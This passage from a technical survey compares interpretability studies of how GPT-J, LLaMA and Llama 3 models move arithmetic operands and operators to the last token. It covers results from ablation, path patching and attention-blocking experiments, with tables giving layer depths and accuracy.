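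Yu and Ananiadou used a cruder method to test single heads in GPT-J, setting each head's parameters to zero and measuring accuracy on two-digit problems, in prompts with digits and prompts with number words. Accuracy fell from 74.5% to 63.6% without L7H0, 64.4% without L13H9, 65.0% without L0H11, 68.8% without L15H6 and 70.8% without L14H14. Three of these heads are in layers 13–15, close to where the block patching effect peaks. L13H9 matters most for subtraction, where accuracy drops from 78.6% to 41.8% without it.

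Zeroing a head's parameters removes its output at every position, so L0H11 and L7H0 may act at the operand tokens, before any transfer. They therefore don't show that GPT-J moves operands to the last token as early as layers 0 and 7. Stolfo and colleagues, and Kantamneni and Tegmark, avoided this ambiguity by patching attention at the last token.

### Pythia, LLaMA 7B and Goat

Stolfo and colleagues show the effects of attention in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat as heatmaps and give no layer numbers in the text. We therefore can't compare these models exactly with GPT-J, where the attention range is layers 11–18 and the peak is layer 13.

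The MLP results give some indirect evidence about where operands arrive in Pythia 2.8B. In the first version of the paper, the MLPs' effect at the last token peaks at layer 20, as in GPT-J, with a noticeable contribution from layers 21–24. If that version counts from 1, the peak is at a relative depth of 0.63 in Pythia's 32 layers and 0.71 in GPT-J's 28. This doesn't show that the operands also arrive relatively earlier in Pythia, since the number of layers between their arrival and the MLP peak may also differ. In same-answer pairs, layer 20 of Pythia still had some effect, alongside layers 17–19, so the layers that work on the operands are less clearly separated from those that write the result than in GPT-J.

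Stolfo and colleagues also used Pythia 2.8B to study questions with three operands, such as "What is the sum of 4 and the product of 5 and 6?". The model initially got only 0.9% of these right. They trained it for two passes over 1,000 sets of numbers for each of 29 templates, which raised accuracy to 39.7%. They measured the effects of attention before and after this training. Because the model got so few questions right before training, the first measurement is weak evidence of how attention moves three operands when the model answers correctly.

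In another variant, GPT-J answered questions written in number words, such as "What is twelve minus three?". It got 81.3% right, probably because the answers ranged only from "one" to "twenty". The effect of the last-token MLPs peaked at the same layer as it did with digits. So the operands must reach the last token in time for the same late MLPs, whether the prompt uses digits or words.

Of the three models, only LLaMA 7B has had individual heads identified in a later study. Yu and Ananiadou zeroed each of the model's 1,024 heads in turn and tested it on 1,600 two-digit problems. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points for most heads and by 10 points or more for only three.

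| Head removed | Relative depth | Accuracy, all operations | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.8% | 96.8% | 94.4% | 56.6% | 51.4% |
| L17H22 | 0.56 | 53.4% | 42.9% | 72.3% | 50.5% | 48.2% |
| L15H9 | 0.50 | 62.1% | 83.2% | 84.6% | 50.9% | 29.5% |
| L14H19 | 0.47 | 62.7% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 51.3% | 13.8% |
| L15H23 | 0.50 | 68.1% | 89.7% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 43.8% |
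| L16H1 | 0.53 | 68.7% | 91.6% | 79.1% | 56.9% | 47.1% |

Yu and Ananiadou argue that earlier attention layers, rather than the strongest heads, transfer the operands. In their view, L17H22, one of the strongest heads, stores parameters for memorised one-digit sums. Their evidence is that removing the most important head for each operation lowers accuracy by similar amounts on one-, two- and three-digit problems, and on problems with and without a carry. For addition, accuracy fell by 59.2% of its original level on steps without a carry and by 57.1% on steps with one.

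But a head that carried an operand would produce the same pattern, because the model needs the operand in all these cases. Yu and Ananiadou also found that removing L17H22 lowers the activation of a late MLP neuron that promotes "8" for "3+5=" from 6.21 to 0.95. That too could happen either because a memorised sum is missing or because the 3 or 5 never reached the last token. The differences between operations are harder to explain if these heads only copy operands. Such a head should matter for division as well as addition, yet L17H22 matters mainly for addition and subtraction, and L14H19 almost only for division. Either these heads do more than copy, or they attend to an operand only for certain operators.

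The attention weights give more direct evidence that the middle layers move operands. When Yu and Ananiadou passed the vector for the token "3" through the value and output matrices of layer 15 and translated the result into tokens, they got "three", "Three", "triple" and "triangle". The untransformed vector gave unrelated fragments such as "rd" and "rum". Attention in layer 15 can therefore write the identity of an operand in a form close to the output vocabulary. The test covers what the matrices do to a number, but not how strongly the last token attends to it.

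### The reported layers on one scale

All the layer numbers below count from 0, on the reading of the 2023 paper given above.

| Model | Study | What the study measured | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Stolfo and colleagues | Patching all attention in a layer at the last token | 11–18, peak at 13 | 0.43–0.68, peak at 0.50 |
| GPT-J | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Single heads that write a and b at the last token | 9–14, also 16 and 18 | 0.36–0.54, also 0.61 and 0.68 |
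| GPT-J | Yu and Ananiadou | Five heads with the largest loss of accuracy, zeroed at all positions | 0, 7, 13, 14 and 15 | 0.04, 0.29, 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 |
| LLaMA 7B | Yu and Ananiadou | Five heads with the largest loss of accuracy, zeroed at all positions | 14–17 | 0.47–0.56 |

For GPT-J, the second row gives the most specific evidence of operand movement, and the first adds a peak from a wider range of operations. Both include layers 11–14, at relative depths of 0.43 to 0.54. LLaMA 7B's most important heads lie at similar depths, but the ablations don't establish what those heads do, so this is weaker evidence that the two models move operands at the same relative depth.

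## LLaMA 2 and Llama 3: individual heads that carry operands and operators

Yu and Ananiadou used ablations to rank heads in LLaMA 7B by importance, but did not determine what those heads do. Two studies of later Meta models, LLaMA2-7B and Llama3-8B, combine interventions on single heads with a record of where each head attends. Both models have 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a layer number means the same relative depth in both. Meta trained the models separately, so heads with the same label, such as L15H13, have no particular connection.

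### Path patching in LLaMA2-7B

*Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) used sentences that contain a calculation, such as "42 plus 34 is equal to". For addition, the researchers generated 10,000 sentences from 36 templates, including bare equations, questions and short word problems, and kept those that the model completed correctly. LLaMA 2 writes numbers digit by digit, so in one example the prompt already includes the 7 of 76 and the model has to predict the 6.

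Each sentence has a partner with the same grammar and the same numbers but no calculation. "42 plus 34" becomes "42 nothing 34", and "3 + 5 =" becomes "3 < 5 =". For each of the 1,024 heads, Zhang and colleagues replaced the head's output at the last token with its output from the partner sentence. They held all other heads at their original outputs, let the MLPs recompute, and measured

effect = (logit of the right answer after the patch − logit before) / logit before

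Patching L12H22 (12.22 in the paper's notation), the head the researchers single out, lowers the logit by 14% on average, for example from 20 to 17.2. The researchers call a head a key head if patching it lowers the logit by more than 5%. Fewer than 5% of the heads play a notable part.

The pseudocode in the main text differs from this procedure. It holds every other component fixed, including the MLPs, so it would measure only a head's direct contribution to the output. The appendix version lets the MLPs respond, which suits operand-moving heads better because they work through MLPs. Neither version counts a head's influence through later heads. The appendix version therefore measures an effect between the total and direct effects that Kantamneni and Tegmark compared in GPT-J.

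According to Zhang and colleagues, the key heads start in layer 12 and are mostly in layers 12–17, at relative depths of 0.41 to 0.56. Their list of the top ten heads is more spread out: L11H8, L12H22, L13H11, L14H27, L15H26, L16H0, L18H24, L18H26, L22H25 and L30H31. Only five of the ten are in layers 12–17, and L11H8 comes before the stated start, so the range shows where key heads are most common rather than where they begin and end. Only two MLPs come after L30H31, so it more likely helps to write the answer than to move operands.

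The researchers then averaged each key head's attention from the last token over 1,000 sentences. L12H22 and L13H11 each attend mainly to both operands. L11H8 and L14H2 attend mainly to the operator, whether it is a symbol or a word such as "plus". In a separate test on powers, L15H15 also attended to the operands.

### What "42 nothing 34" can show about operands

Patching can't reveal a head that copies 42 to the last token in every sentence, because both sentences in the pair contain 42 and 34. The 14.0% drop means L12H22 behaves differently when there is nothing to calculate.

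In sentences of the form "42 plus 34", "42" comes before "plus", so the residual stream at "42" is identical in both sentences. The content that L12H22 can copy from there is therefore the same, and only the share of attention it gives to "42" can differ. At "34", which comes after the operator, both the share and the content can differ. The simplest explanation is that L12H22 attends less to the numbers when no operation connects them. In that case the patch does remove operand information from the last token, but only as a side effect of removing the operation. Zhang and colleagues analysed attention in the true sentences, and comparing it with attention in the partner sentences would test this explanation.

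The search is therefore good at finding operator heads and operand heads that depend on the operation. It can miss heads that copy numbers regardless of the operation. A pair such as "42 plus 34" and "42 plus 17" would reveal them.

The knockout tests are better evidence about operands. Zhang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over many partner sentences. Those sentences contain different numbers, so the average removes the specific operands along with the operation. Knocking out the top ten heads reduced accuracy by 69%, and knocking out six of them (L11H8, L12H22, L13H11, L15H26, L16H0 and L22H25) reduced it by 56%. Removing heads in random order changed accuracy by no more than about 2%. On SVAMP, a set of published word problems, removing the key heads lowered accuracy by 22.9 percentage points, from 34.7% to 11.8%. General language ability hardly suffered, since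 the score on the humanities questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell only from 42.9% to 42.6%.

One example suggests that the model can also move numbers without these heads. Given "The war lasted 5 years from 1723 to 172", the intact model continues with 8. Without the key heads, it continues with 3, the last digit of the start year. The model can still copy a digit from the sentence, but it no longer adds 5 to it.

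### When the operands appear at LLaMA2-7B's last token

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the operands without intervening. At each layer they took the vector x that enters the MLP at the last token and compared it with the vector u that the output matrix uses for an operand:

similarity = (x · u) / (|x| |u|)

The similarity is close to zero up to layer 12, rises sharply over layers 12–17 for both operands, and then gradually falls until the last layer. LLaMA's MLPs read the attention output of their own layer, so a rise that begins in layer 12 fits the position of head L12H22. The appendix gives the turning points as layers 13, 18 and 28. The first two are one higher than in the main text, possibly because the appendix's layer numbering starts at 1. This shifts them by 0.03 in relative depth.

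The rise in similarity is easier to interpret than the fall. Something clearly starts to write the operands in layer 12, although the measure, like the logit lens, detects operands only in the format of the output matrix and could miss operands that arrive earlier in another format. The fall doesn't have to mean that the model discards the operands. Every later layer adds to the residual stream, and if x doubles in length while its operand part stays the same, the similarity halves.

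Zhang and colleagues interpret the fall as the stage at which MLPs turn the operands into the answer. For "4 + 3 =", the MLPs in layers 17 and 19 mainly promote 3 and 4, the next two promote 6 and 1, and those in layers 22, 23, 25 and 27 promote 7. Patching gives a similar boundary, since MLPs before layer 17 have almost no effect and those after it have effects of around 10%. The patching result has the same weakness as the search for heads. An MLP before layer 17 that only processed the operands would do the same in "42 nothing 34", so patching it would have no effect.

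### Three heads that all four operations share in Llama3-8B

For Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues used random pairs of four-token prompts, so both the numbers and the operation could differ within a pair. They used 100 correctly answered prompts per operation to search for heads and another 100 to evaluate the result. They scored each patch by its indirect effect, as Stolfo and colleagues had, and let later heads respond to the change.

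Very few heads had a strong effect. To find out how many the model needs, Nikankin and colleagues kept all the MLPs and a small set of heads, and replaced the output of every other head with its mean over arithmetic prompts of all four operations. They measured the faithfulness of this circuit c in two steps:

NL(c) = logit of the right answer / highest logit of any token

F(c) = [NL(c) − NL(∅)] / [NL(M) − NL(∅)]

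M is the full model, for which NL is 1 because it answers these prompts correctly, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced by its mean. High faithfulness means that the right answer's logit is at or near the top, so a circuit can have high faithfulness and still answer incorrectly. For example, suppose that NL(∅) is 0.60 and that the circuit gives the right answer a logit of 19.8 and a wrong answer 20. NL(c) is then 0.99 and the faithfulness is 0.39 / 0.40, or about 0.98, although the circuit gets this prompt wrong.

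Three heads appear in the circuits for all four operations: L2H2, L15H13 and L16H21.

| Operation | Number of heads | Faithfulness | Heads besides L2H2, L15H13 and L16H21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 0.97 | L5H3, L5H31, L14H12 |
| Subtraction | 6 | 0.98 | L13H21, L13H22, L14H12 |
| Multiplication | 20 | 0.90 | L5H30, L8H15, L9H26, L13H18, L13H21, L13H22, L14H12, L14H13, L15H8, L15H14, L15H15, L16H3, L17H24, L17H26, L18H16, L20H2, L22H1 |
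| Division | 6 | 0.96 | L5H31, L15H14, L18H16 |

Together, the four circuits contain 22 distinct heads, about 2% of the model's total. All six subtraction heads also belong to the multiplication circuit, so multiplication seems to need additional heads rather than a separate set. In LLaMA2-7B, Zhang and colleagues found more key heads for multiplication and division than for addition and subtraction. Division in Llama3-8B doesn't fit that pattern, which may be because many of its prompts are easy. They use whole-number division, and about half of the possible prompts have the answer 0. For those, the model only has to detect that the second number is larger than the first.

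Averaged over the prompts, L16H21 attends from the last token to the first operand, L15H13 to the second operand and L2H2 to the operator. The second operand arrives one layer before the first, and the operator arrives 13 layers before the second operand. If the two operand heads are the main carriers, the MLP in layer 16 is the first that can combine both operands.

The four-token prompts always place the first operand three tokens before "=", the operator two and the second operand one, so they can't show whether L2H2 attends to operators or simply to the token two positions back. The operand heads raise the same question, but Mamidanna and colleagues also tested them on prompts such as "A + B + C =", in which the first two operands are further from the end. L16H21 still attends to the first operand and L15H13 to the second, while L15H3 attends to the third. Both shared operand heads are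 also among the most important heads in the same study's removal test.

### What the shared heads copy

When Nikankin and colleagues blocked earlier attention from carrying information into the positions that the shared heads read from, the circuit performed as well as before, so each head seems to copy only its own source token. For L15H13, they zeroed every attention pattern that could carry information from earlier tokens to the second operand.

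The strength of this evidence depends on the head. L16H21 was almost certain to pass the test because no arithmetic token comes before the first operand. For L2H2, only layers 0 and 1 could have brought the first operand to the operator's position. L15H13 provides the strongest evidence because 15 layers of attention could have combined the second operand with information from earlier tokens.

The copied vector carries numerical properties of the operand as well as its token identity. Nikankin and colleagues found that neurons in the first MLP respond to such properties of the number at their position. One responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and a third to numbers that end in 8. About 1% of the first MLP's neurons were enough for the circuit to work well.

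A different method gives a picture of what arrives at the last token. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a substitute for each attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of Llama3-8B. The substitute has about 32,000 small units per layer, of which 128 are active at any token, and each unit writes along a single direction of the residual stream. For "36+62=", the researchers found three units that bring the first operand to the last token and three that bring the second:

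| Operand | Layer | What the three units respond to | Only number that fits all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 27 to 43; last digit 4, 5 or 6; last digit 6, 7 or 8 | 36 |
| Second | 15 | 38 to 63; 55 to 99; last digit 2 | 62 |

The layers and their order match those of L16H21 and L15H13, although the units are much smaller than heads. This agreement is strong evidence that the order isn't an artefact of Nikankin and colleagues' patching method.

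Two of the same units, both in layer 15, complicate the description of L15H13 as the head for the second operand, because in subtraction they respond to the last digit of whichever operand is smaller. Nikankin and colleagues excluded negative answers, so the second operand in their subtraction prompts is never the larger one. We therefore can't tell from their data whether L15H13 reads the second operand or the smaller one when the model subtracts.

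Independent evidence also supports the first operand's arrival in layer 16. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, overwrote the residual stream at the last token of one addition prompt with the stream from another. With layers numbered from 0, the model never gave the other prompt's answer when the stream was overwritten after layer 15 or earlier, and always did when it was overwritten after layer 16. Switching off attention from layer 16 onward reduced accuracy to about zero, while switching it off from layer 17 onward left at least 99.9%. Yan numbers the layers from 1 and places the boundary at layer 16 in some passages and 17 in others, but the measurements consistently show that the last layer where attention is needed is the seventeenth, which contains L16H21.

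### The heads on the depth scale

| Model | Head | What it mainly attends to | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | L11H8 | Operator | 0.38 |
| LLaMA2-7B | L12H22 | Both operands | 0.41 |
| LLaMA2-7B | L13H11 | Both operands | 0.44 |
| LLaMA2-7B | L14H2 | Operator | 0.47 |
| Llama3-8B | L2H2 | Operator | 0.09 |
| Llama3-8B | L15H13 | Second operand | 0.50 |
| Llama3-8B | L16H21 | First operand | 0.53 |

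The best-documented operand heads are two to four layers earlier in LLaMA2-7B than in Llama3-8B. This doesn't establish that Llama3-8B moves its operands later, because LLaMA2-7B has other key heads up to layer 17, and its full range of 0.41 to 0.56 includes both operand heads of Llama3-8B. The studies also use different counterfactuals and prompts, and the models split numbers into tokens differently. The LLaMA2-7B paper reports similar mechanisms in LLaMA2-13B, and the Llama3-8B paper reports them in Llama3-70B.

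The operator is a different matter. L2H2 acts at a depth of 0.09, far earlier than any other head in the table.

### Why the operator can arrive so early

A head in layer 2 can copy the operator in usable form because the operator is one of four symbols and its token already identifies it. This does not explain why the operands move so much later. The first MLP adds numerical features to them in layer 0, so they too might seem ready to move long before layer 15.

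A stronger reason for the order is that the operator can influence which operand information the later heads collect. A head's attention from "=" depends on what the residual stream at "=" contains. Once L2H2 has written the operator there, heads in layers 13 to 18 can behave differently for subtraction and division, and in the circuit lists many of them matter only for some operations. Similarly, some of He and colleagues' units in layer 15 respond to particular second operands in multiplication and division but not in addition or subtraction. The operator information in these units more likely comes from the stream at "=" than from the second operand's position, because blocking attention into that position did no harm in Llama3-8B.

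The late MLPs also need the operator, since roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to that operation. But layer 15 would be early enough for the operator to reach them, and layer 12 would be early enough even for the heads in layer 13. Nothing found so far requires it in layer 2. The residual stream keeps what L2H2 writes, so the model may just be copying the operator as early as possible.

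Probing results are compatible with this order, but they are not causal evidence. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that, in a 32-layer model, probes can detect the structure of an addition problem in early layers, while the features needed for the arithmetic become prominent only in layers 14–18.

Mamidanna and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B solved three-operand additions even when its tokens exchanged no prompt-specific information in the first 15 layers. This result is compatible with an early operator head, because they replaced each token's vector with an average over prompts that had different numbers but the same operators. The vector at "=" could therefore still contain the operator. Nikankin and colleagues averaged over all four operations, so in their test a head had to supply the operator.

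Results from other models give less reason to expect the operator to move early. In LLaMA2-7B, the operator heads L11H8 and L14H2 are in the same part of the model as the operand heads. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) found a similar overlap in GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 44 layers. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in one operand or in the operator, such as "78 + 62 =" and "78 - 62 =", and exchanged the output of one attention layer at the last token. When the operator differed, the strongest example they give is layer 14, where the exchange lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 30%. They conclude that both operands and operator move in layers 12–19. The paper numbers the final layer 44, so layer 14 is at a relative depth of 0.32 and the range runs from 0.27 to 0.43.

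The logit lens would have placed the operator much later. In the same model, Baeumel and colleagues found that "+" became a reliable prediction after attention only at layer 37, a depth of 0.84. The operator information had been affecting the answer for more than 20 layers before it appeared in a form the output matrix could decode.

Part of the difference between LLaMA2-7B and Llama3-8B may come from the methods. If an early head mainly affects where later heads attend, Zhang and colleagues' patching would miss it, because they held the later heads fixed. Their sentences also put the operator at different distances from the end, so a head that attends two tokens back would be useless. The GPT-NeoX-20B experiment let later heads respond and still pointed to the middle layers. L2H2's role may therefore be specific to Llama3-8B or to four-token prompts. Patching L2H2 with only the operator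 changed, in sentences where the operator's position varies, would separate these possibilities.

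## The first and last layers at which operands must be moved

Patching shows where operands move in a model that otherwise runs normally, but not how much of that movement is necessary, because another head might move the same number a few layers earlier or later. Mamidanna and colleagues therefore blocked attention between tokens in Llama-3-8B until the model could no longer add. For sums of three numbers, the model needed to attend to the operands only in layers 15 and 16. Yan later used different interventions and also found that layer 16 was the last one needed.

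Different experiments test whether layers are sufficient, necessary or normally used for moving operands to the last token. A set of layers is sufficient if the model still answers correctly when operands can reach the last token only in those layers. A layer is necessary if blocking attention in that layer alone makes the model fail. The model normally uses a layer if changing the operand information that passes through it, in an otherwise intact run, changes the answer. The model may normally ignore a sufficient set of layers, and it may not need a layer it normally uses if other layers can move the operands instead.

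### How the two ablation methods work

Mamidanna and colleagues worked mainly with sums of three numbers from 0 to 100, as in "42 + 20 + 15 =". The last token is the space after the equals sign. Llama-3-8B gets 99.4% of these sums right. Faithfulness here is the share of those correctly answered prompts that a reduced model also gets right. This is stricter than Nikankin and colleagues' logit-based measure, which can be high even when the answer is wrong.

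The first method, context-aware mean ablation, makes tokens wait before they learn about each other. Take the token "20" in the example. The researchers run the early layers on many prompts that have 20 in the same place but other numbers before it, such as "7 + 20" and "88 + 20", and average the resulting vectors at "20". They then put this average into the run on the original prompt, in place of the vector that the early layers computed there. If the wait lasts L layers, the replacement at position *t* is

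h̃*ₜ* = E[ h*ₜ*⁽ᴸ⁾(x′) | x′*ₜ* = x*ₜ* ]

where h*ₜ*⁽ᴸ⁾(x′) is the residual stream at position *t* after L layers on prompt x′, and E is the average over random prompts for the same task with the same token at position *t*. The average still identifies 20 as the second term of an addition, but it no longer depends on 42. The final space is the same token in every prompt, so its average covers all three operands and identifies none of them.

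Attention-based peeking controls which tokens each position can read in each layer after the wait. To block a token, the experimenter sets its attention score to minus infinity before the head computes its attention shares, which makes that token's share exactly zero. In the transfer layers, the last token can read all tokens, while every other token can read only itself. In later layers, the last token can read only itself too. Every token also keeps access to the marker at the start of the prompt, which attracts a large share of attention in many language models. Blocking access to that marker ruined performance.

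### Two layers are enough for A + B + C

Mamidanna and colleagues first lengthened the wait and left the later layers intact. Faithfulness stayed high when the wait covered up to 15 layers (0 to 14) and collapsed when it also covered layer 15. With the wait fixed at 15 layers, they stopped all tokens except the last from attending to each other in the remaining layers, and performance didn't drop. They then reduced the number of layers in which the last token could attend to the operands, and found that layers 15 and 16 were enough for a faithfulness of 99.5%.

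Across all the combinations the researchers tried for A + B + C, performance was high only if the wait ended by layer 14 and the transfer period included layer 16. A model that waits for ten layers and then has free access to the operands in layers 10 to 15 fails, even though it has six transfer layers instead of two.

In the reduced model, 42 and 20 first meet at the last token. Llama-3-8B therefore doesn't need to compute 62 at the token "20" and then add 15 to it. The full model could still do some of this, since the experiment establishes only that layers 15 and 16 are sufficient. The same two layers also work for most other three-operand tasks, including in Llama-3.1-8B:

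| Task | Llama-3-8B: accuracy of full model | Llama-3-8B: faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy of full model | Llama-3.1-8B: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |

The exception is A − B + C in Llama-3-8B. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model may have no consistent way of solving these problems, which would explain both low figures. Llama-3.1-8B solves them reliably, and the two layers are enough in that model. The reduced Llama-3-8B fails almost completely on word problems and Python code.

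### What the early layers still provide

The waiting layers are far from idle. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four simpler ways to make tokens wait, and none of them produced a single correct answer:

- copying each token's initial vector straight to the end of the wait;
- averaging over prompts of random tokens from the whole vocabulary;
- letting each token read only itself and the start marker in every waiting layer;
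- running each token through the early layers alone, with only the start marker before it.

All four remove the arithmetic context along with the operands. The model seems to need early attention to establish, for instance, that the prompt is a sum and that 20 is its second term. So the finding that information need not be moved in layers 0 to 14 applies only to information about particular operands.

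The result also doesn't apply to operators. The averages keep the operators fixed, so they already supply what L2H2, the early operator head, would otherwise have to write at the last token. If the averages had included prompts with mixed operators, the last token would also have had to collect the operators in layers 15 and 16, and the reduced model might have failed.

### Blocking one layer at a time

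To test whether the two layers are necessary, Mamidanna and colleagues returned to the full Llama-3-8B. In one layer at a time, they stopped the last token from attending to any earlier token except the start marker, and left all other attention in place. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop in performance on every task they tested, so that layer is necessary for all of them. Blocking layer 16 caused a large drop on all but two tasks, which the model can apparently do without that layer.

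Blocking layer 13 also hurt performance on A − B + C and A − B − C. This is puzzling because the reduced model keeps 99.5% of the full model's correct answers on A − B − C, even though layer 13 is part of its wait. Mamidanna and colleagues do not explain it. A likely explanation is that layer 13 carries information about the operation. Both tasks begin with a subtraction, and Nikankin and colleagues' subtraction circuit includes two heads in that layer, L13H21 and L13H22. If these heads carry to the last token the information that B must be subtracted, blocking them removes that information from the full model, whereas the average supplies it to the reduced one. If they carried the value of B, the average would have erased it. The layer 13 result is therefore weak evidence that operands have to move before layer 15.

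### Which heads in layers 15 and 16 matter

Layers 15 and 16 contain 64 heads. Mamidanna and colleagues removed them one by one, each time choosing the head whose loss did the least damage. They did this in the reduced model and again in the full one. For A + B + C, the last five heads were the same in both:

| Heads left in layers 15 and 16 | Accuracy, reduced model | Accuracy, full model |
|---|---|---|
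| L15H3, L15H13, L15H31, L16H1, L16H21 | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| L15H3, L15H13, L16H1, L16H21 | 93.0% | 90.6% |
| L15H3, L15H13, L16H21 | 64.5% | 54.8% |
| L15H3, L16H21 | 8.5% | 6.6% |

The three heads in the third row can together move every number to the last token, but the model then gets only about 55% to 65% of the sums right, so L15H31 and L16H1 must add something the other three don't.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) worked out the roles of these heads in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* so that they could test whether AI agents can explain them. Using 99 sums that the full Llama-3-8B answers correctly, they set each head's output at the last token to zero. They also replaced it with the head's output from a prompt with one different operand, and counted how often the model switched to that prompt's answer.

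| Head | Operand it mainly attends to | Average share of attention on that operand | Accuracy with the head's output set to zero | Switches to the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L16H21 | First | 0.98 | 19.2% | 98.0% |
| L15H13 | Second | 0.88 | 37.4% | 47.5% |
| L15H3 | Third | 0.84 | 74.7% | 2.0% |
| L15H31 | Third | 0.51 | 98.0% | – |
| L16H1 | Third | 0.52 | No drop | – |

The model normally uses L16H21 and needs it to answer correctly. When the head delivers a different first operand, the answer changes accordingly in almost every case. Blocking only its attention to the first operand lowered accuracy to 10.1%. Blocking its attention to either of the other two operands had no effect, so the drop is not just a general effect of disturbing the head.

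The model has backup heads for the third operand. Accuracy is still 74.7% without L15H3, but it falls to 41.4% when L15H31 is also removed, and to 12.1% when L16H1 is removed as well. L16H1 would look irrelevant in any test that removes one head at a time. One of the agents initially took it for a main carrier of the third operand. When removing it alone didn't hurt accuracy, the agent proposed that it was a backup, and confirmed this by removing all three heads together. The backups also help explain why replacing L15H3's output rarely changes the answer, since L15H31 still supplies the original number.

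Roles are less clearly divided among the heads when the third number is subtracted. For A + B + C, the last two heads remaining in the reduced model are L15H3 and L16H21. For A + B − C, they are L15H13 and L16H21, and L15H3 drops out before three other heads in layer 16. The layers vary less across these tasks than the individual heads do.

### Looser limits in Pythia and GPT-J

Mamidanna and colleagues applied the same procedure to Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using sums of two numbers because both models are poor at adding three. Performance declines gradually as the wait gets longer, without the sharp boundary seen in Llama-3-8B, and remains reasonable up to about 11 layers. Both models also need more transfer layers than Llama-3-8B.

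After inspecting all the combinations, the researchers chose layers 9 to 15 for Pythia-6.9B and 9 to 16 for GPT-J. For A + B, these ranges give a faithfulness of 62.0% in Pythia-6.9B and 64.7% in GPT-J, compared with 85.4% for layers 15 and 16 in Llama-3-8B. The reduced versions of Pythia and GPT-J get more than a third of the sums wrong that the full models get right. Even the full models answer only 58.4% and 55.9% of these sums correctly.

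The range for GPT-J fits well with the heads that Kantamneni and Tegmark found by patching. Of the 11 heads they classed as carrying only operands, ten are in layers 9 to 16. The other is in layer 18, after the transfer period, so it can't move operands to the last token in the reduced model. The same is true of any mixed heads in layers 17 and 18. This could account for part of the lost accuracy, although the waiting average may also lower accuracy more in GPT-J than in Llama.

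These ranges are compromises between faithfulness and length, so they are less precise than the Llama result. The layers in each range are sufficient for most of the sums that model can do, but it is unknown whether any single layer is necessary, because the researchers blocked layers one at a time only in Llama-3-8B.

### The last layer for three-digit addition

Yan studied Llama-3-8B on prompts such as "Calculate: 315+268 = ", with a space at the end and an answer between 200 and 999. The model answers about 99% of them correctly with a single token.

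In one experiment, Yan ran the model on one prompt and, after a chosen layer, replaced either the residual stream at the last token or the streams at all the other tokens with those from a second prompt. If the second prompt was "Calculate: 442+317 = ", the replacement counted as a success only if the model then answered exactly 759. In another experiment, Yan set the output of every attention head to zero from a chosen layer to the end of the model.

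| Intervention | Layers in Yan's tables | Layers counted from 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the last token | 0–16 | Initial vectors and layers 0–15 | 0% successful swaps |
| Overwrite the last token | 17–32 | 16–31 | 100% successful swaps |
| Overwrite all other tokens | 0–16 | Initial vectors and layers 0–15 | About 99% successful swaps |
| Overwrite all other tokens | 17–32 | 16–31 | About 0% successful swaps |
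| Zero all attention | 17–32 | 16–31 | About 0% accuracy |
| Zero all attention | 18–32 | 17–31 | At least 99.9% accuracy |

The conversion in the third column matters because the paper is inconsistent. Layers in its tables are numbered from 1, as specified in the setup section. According to the main text, zeroing attention from layer 17 onward leaves accuracy unchanged, but accuracy in the table is about 0% for that case.

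The appendix numbers layers both ways. Its formulas end at layer 31, which implies counting from 0, but the axis of its plot uses 0 for the initial vectors and numbers the layers from 1. (The caption describes this plot as the result of the swaps, but the axes show accuracy after zeroing attention.) The contradiction disappears if layer numbers start at 0 in the main text's sentence and at 1 in the table. Both then refer to the same layer as the last one in which the model needs attention. Counted from 0, it is layer 16, which the transfer period in Mamidanna and colleagues' experiment has to include.

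Zeroing attention from a given layer onward shows that attention in layers 0 to 16 is sufficient, and that layer 16 is necessary when no later layer can take its place. Only blocking layer 16 alone can test whether a later layer could do so in the full model. The swaps add evidence about normal use, because the later attention layers still run as usual and can read the other tokens. After layer 16, giving those tokens different numbers no longer makes the model produce the other prompt's answer.

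Yan's interventions also remove attention to the start marker, which Mamidanna and colleagues had to preserve. The two findings are probably compatible. A head that can't attend to the marker must put all its attention on other tokens and may produce disruptive output, whereas a head whose output is set to zero adds nothing.

If the second operand arrives in layer 15 and the first in layer 16, the last token has only the second operand between these layers. Overwriting the last token there should make the model compute 315 + 317, and overwriting the other tokens should make it compute 442 + 268. Neither gives 759, so both kinds of swap should fail. But Yan's table shows no such point, since overwriting the other tokens succeeds about 99% of the time right up to the boundary. Either the model takes both operands from layer 16 with this prompt, or there is an exception just before the boundary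 that the summary figure for the early layers doesn't show.

Separate work on Llama 3 8B makes the hidden exception more plausible. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) also used three-digit sums, but with a solved example in front and no carrying. They looked for the earliest layer at which operand information has reached the last token, so that they could leave earlier MLPs out of their search. The search starts at layer 15 when paired prompts differ in the second operand and at layer 16 when they differ in the first. The order is the same in the head-level studies.

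On the common depth scale, the results are as follows:

| Model | Task | Intervention | Layers | Relative depth | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | A + B + C | Wait, then limited access | 15–16 | 0.50–0.53 | Sufficient |
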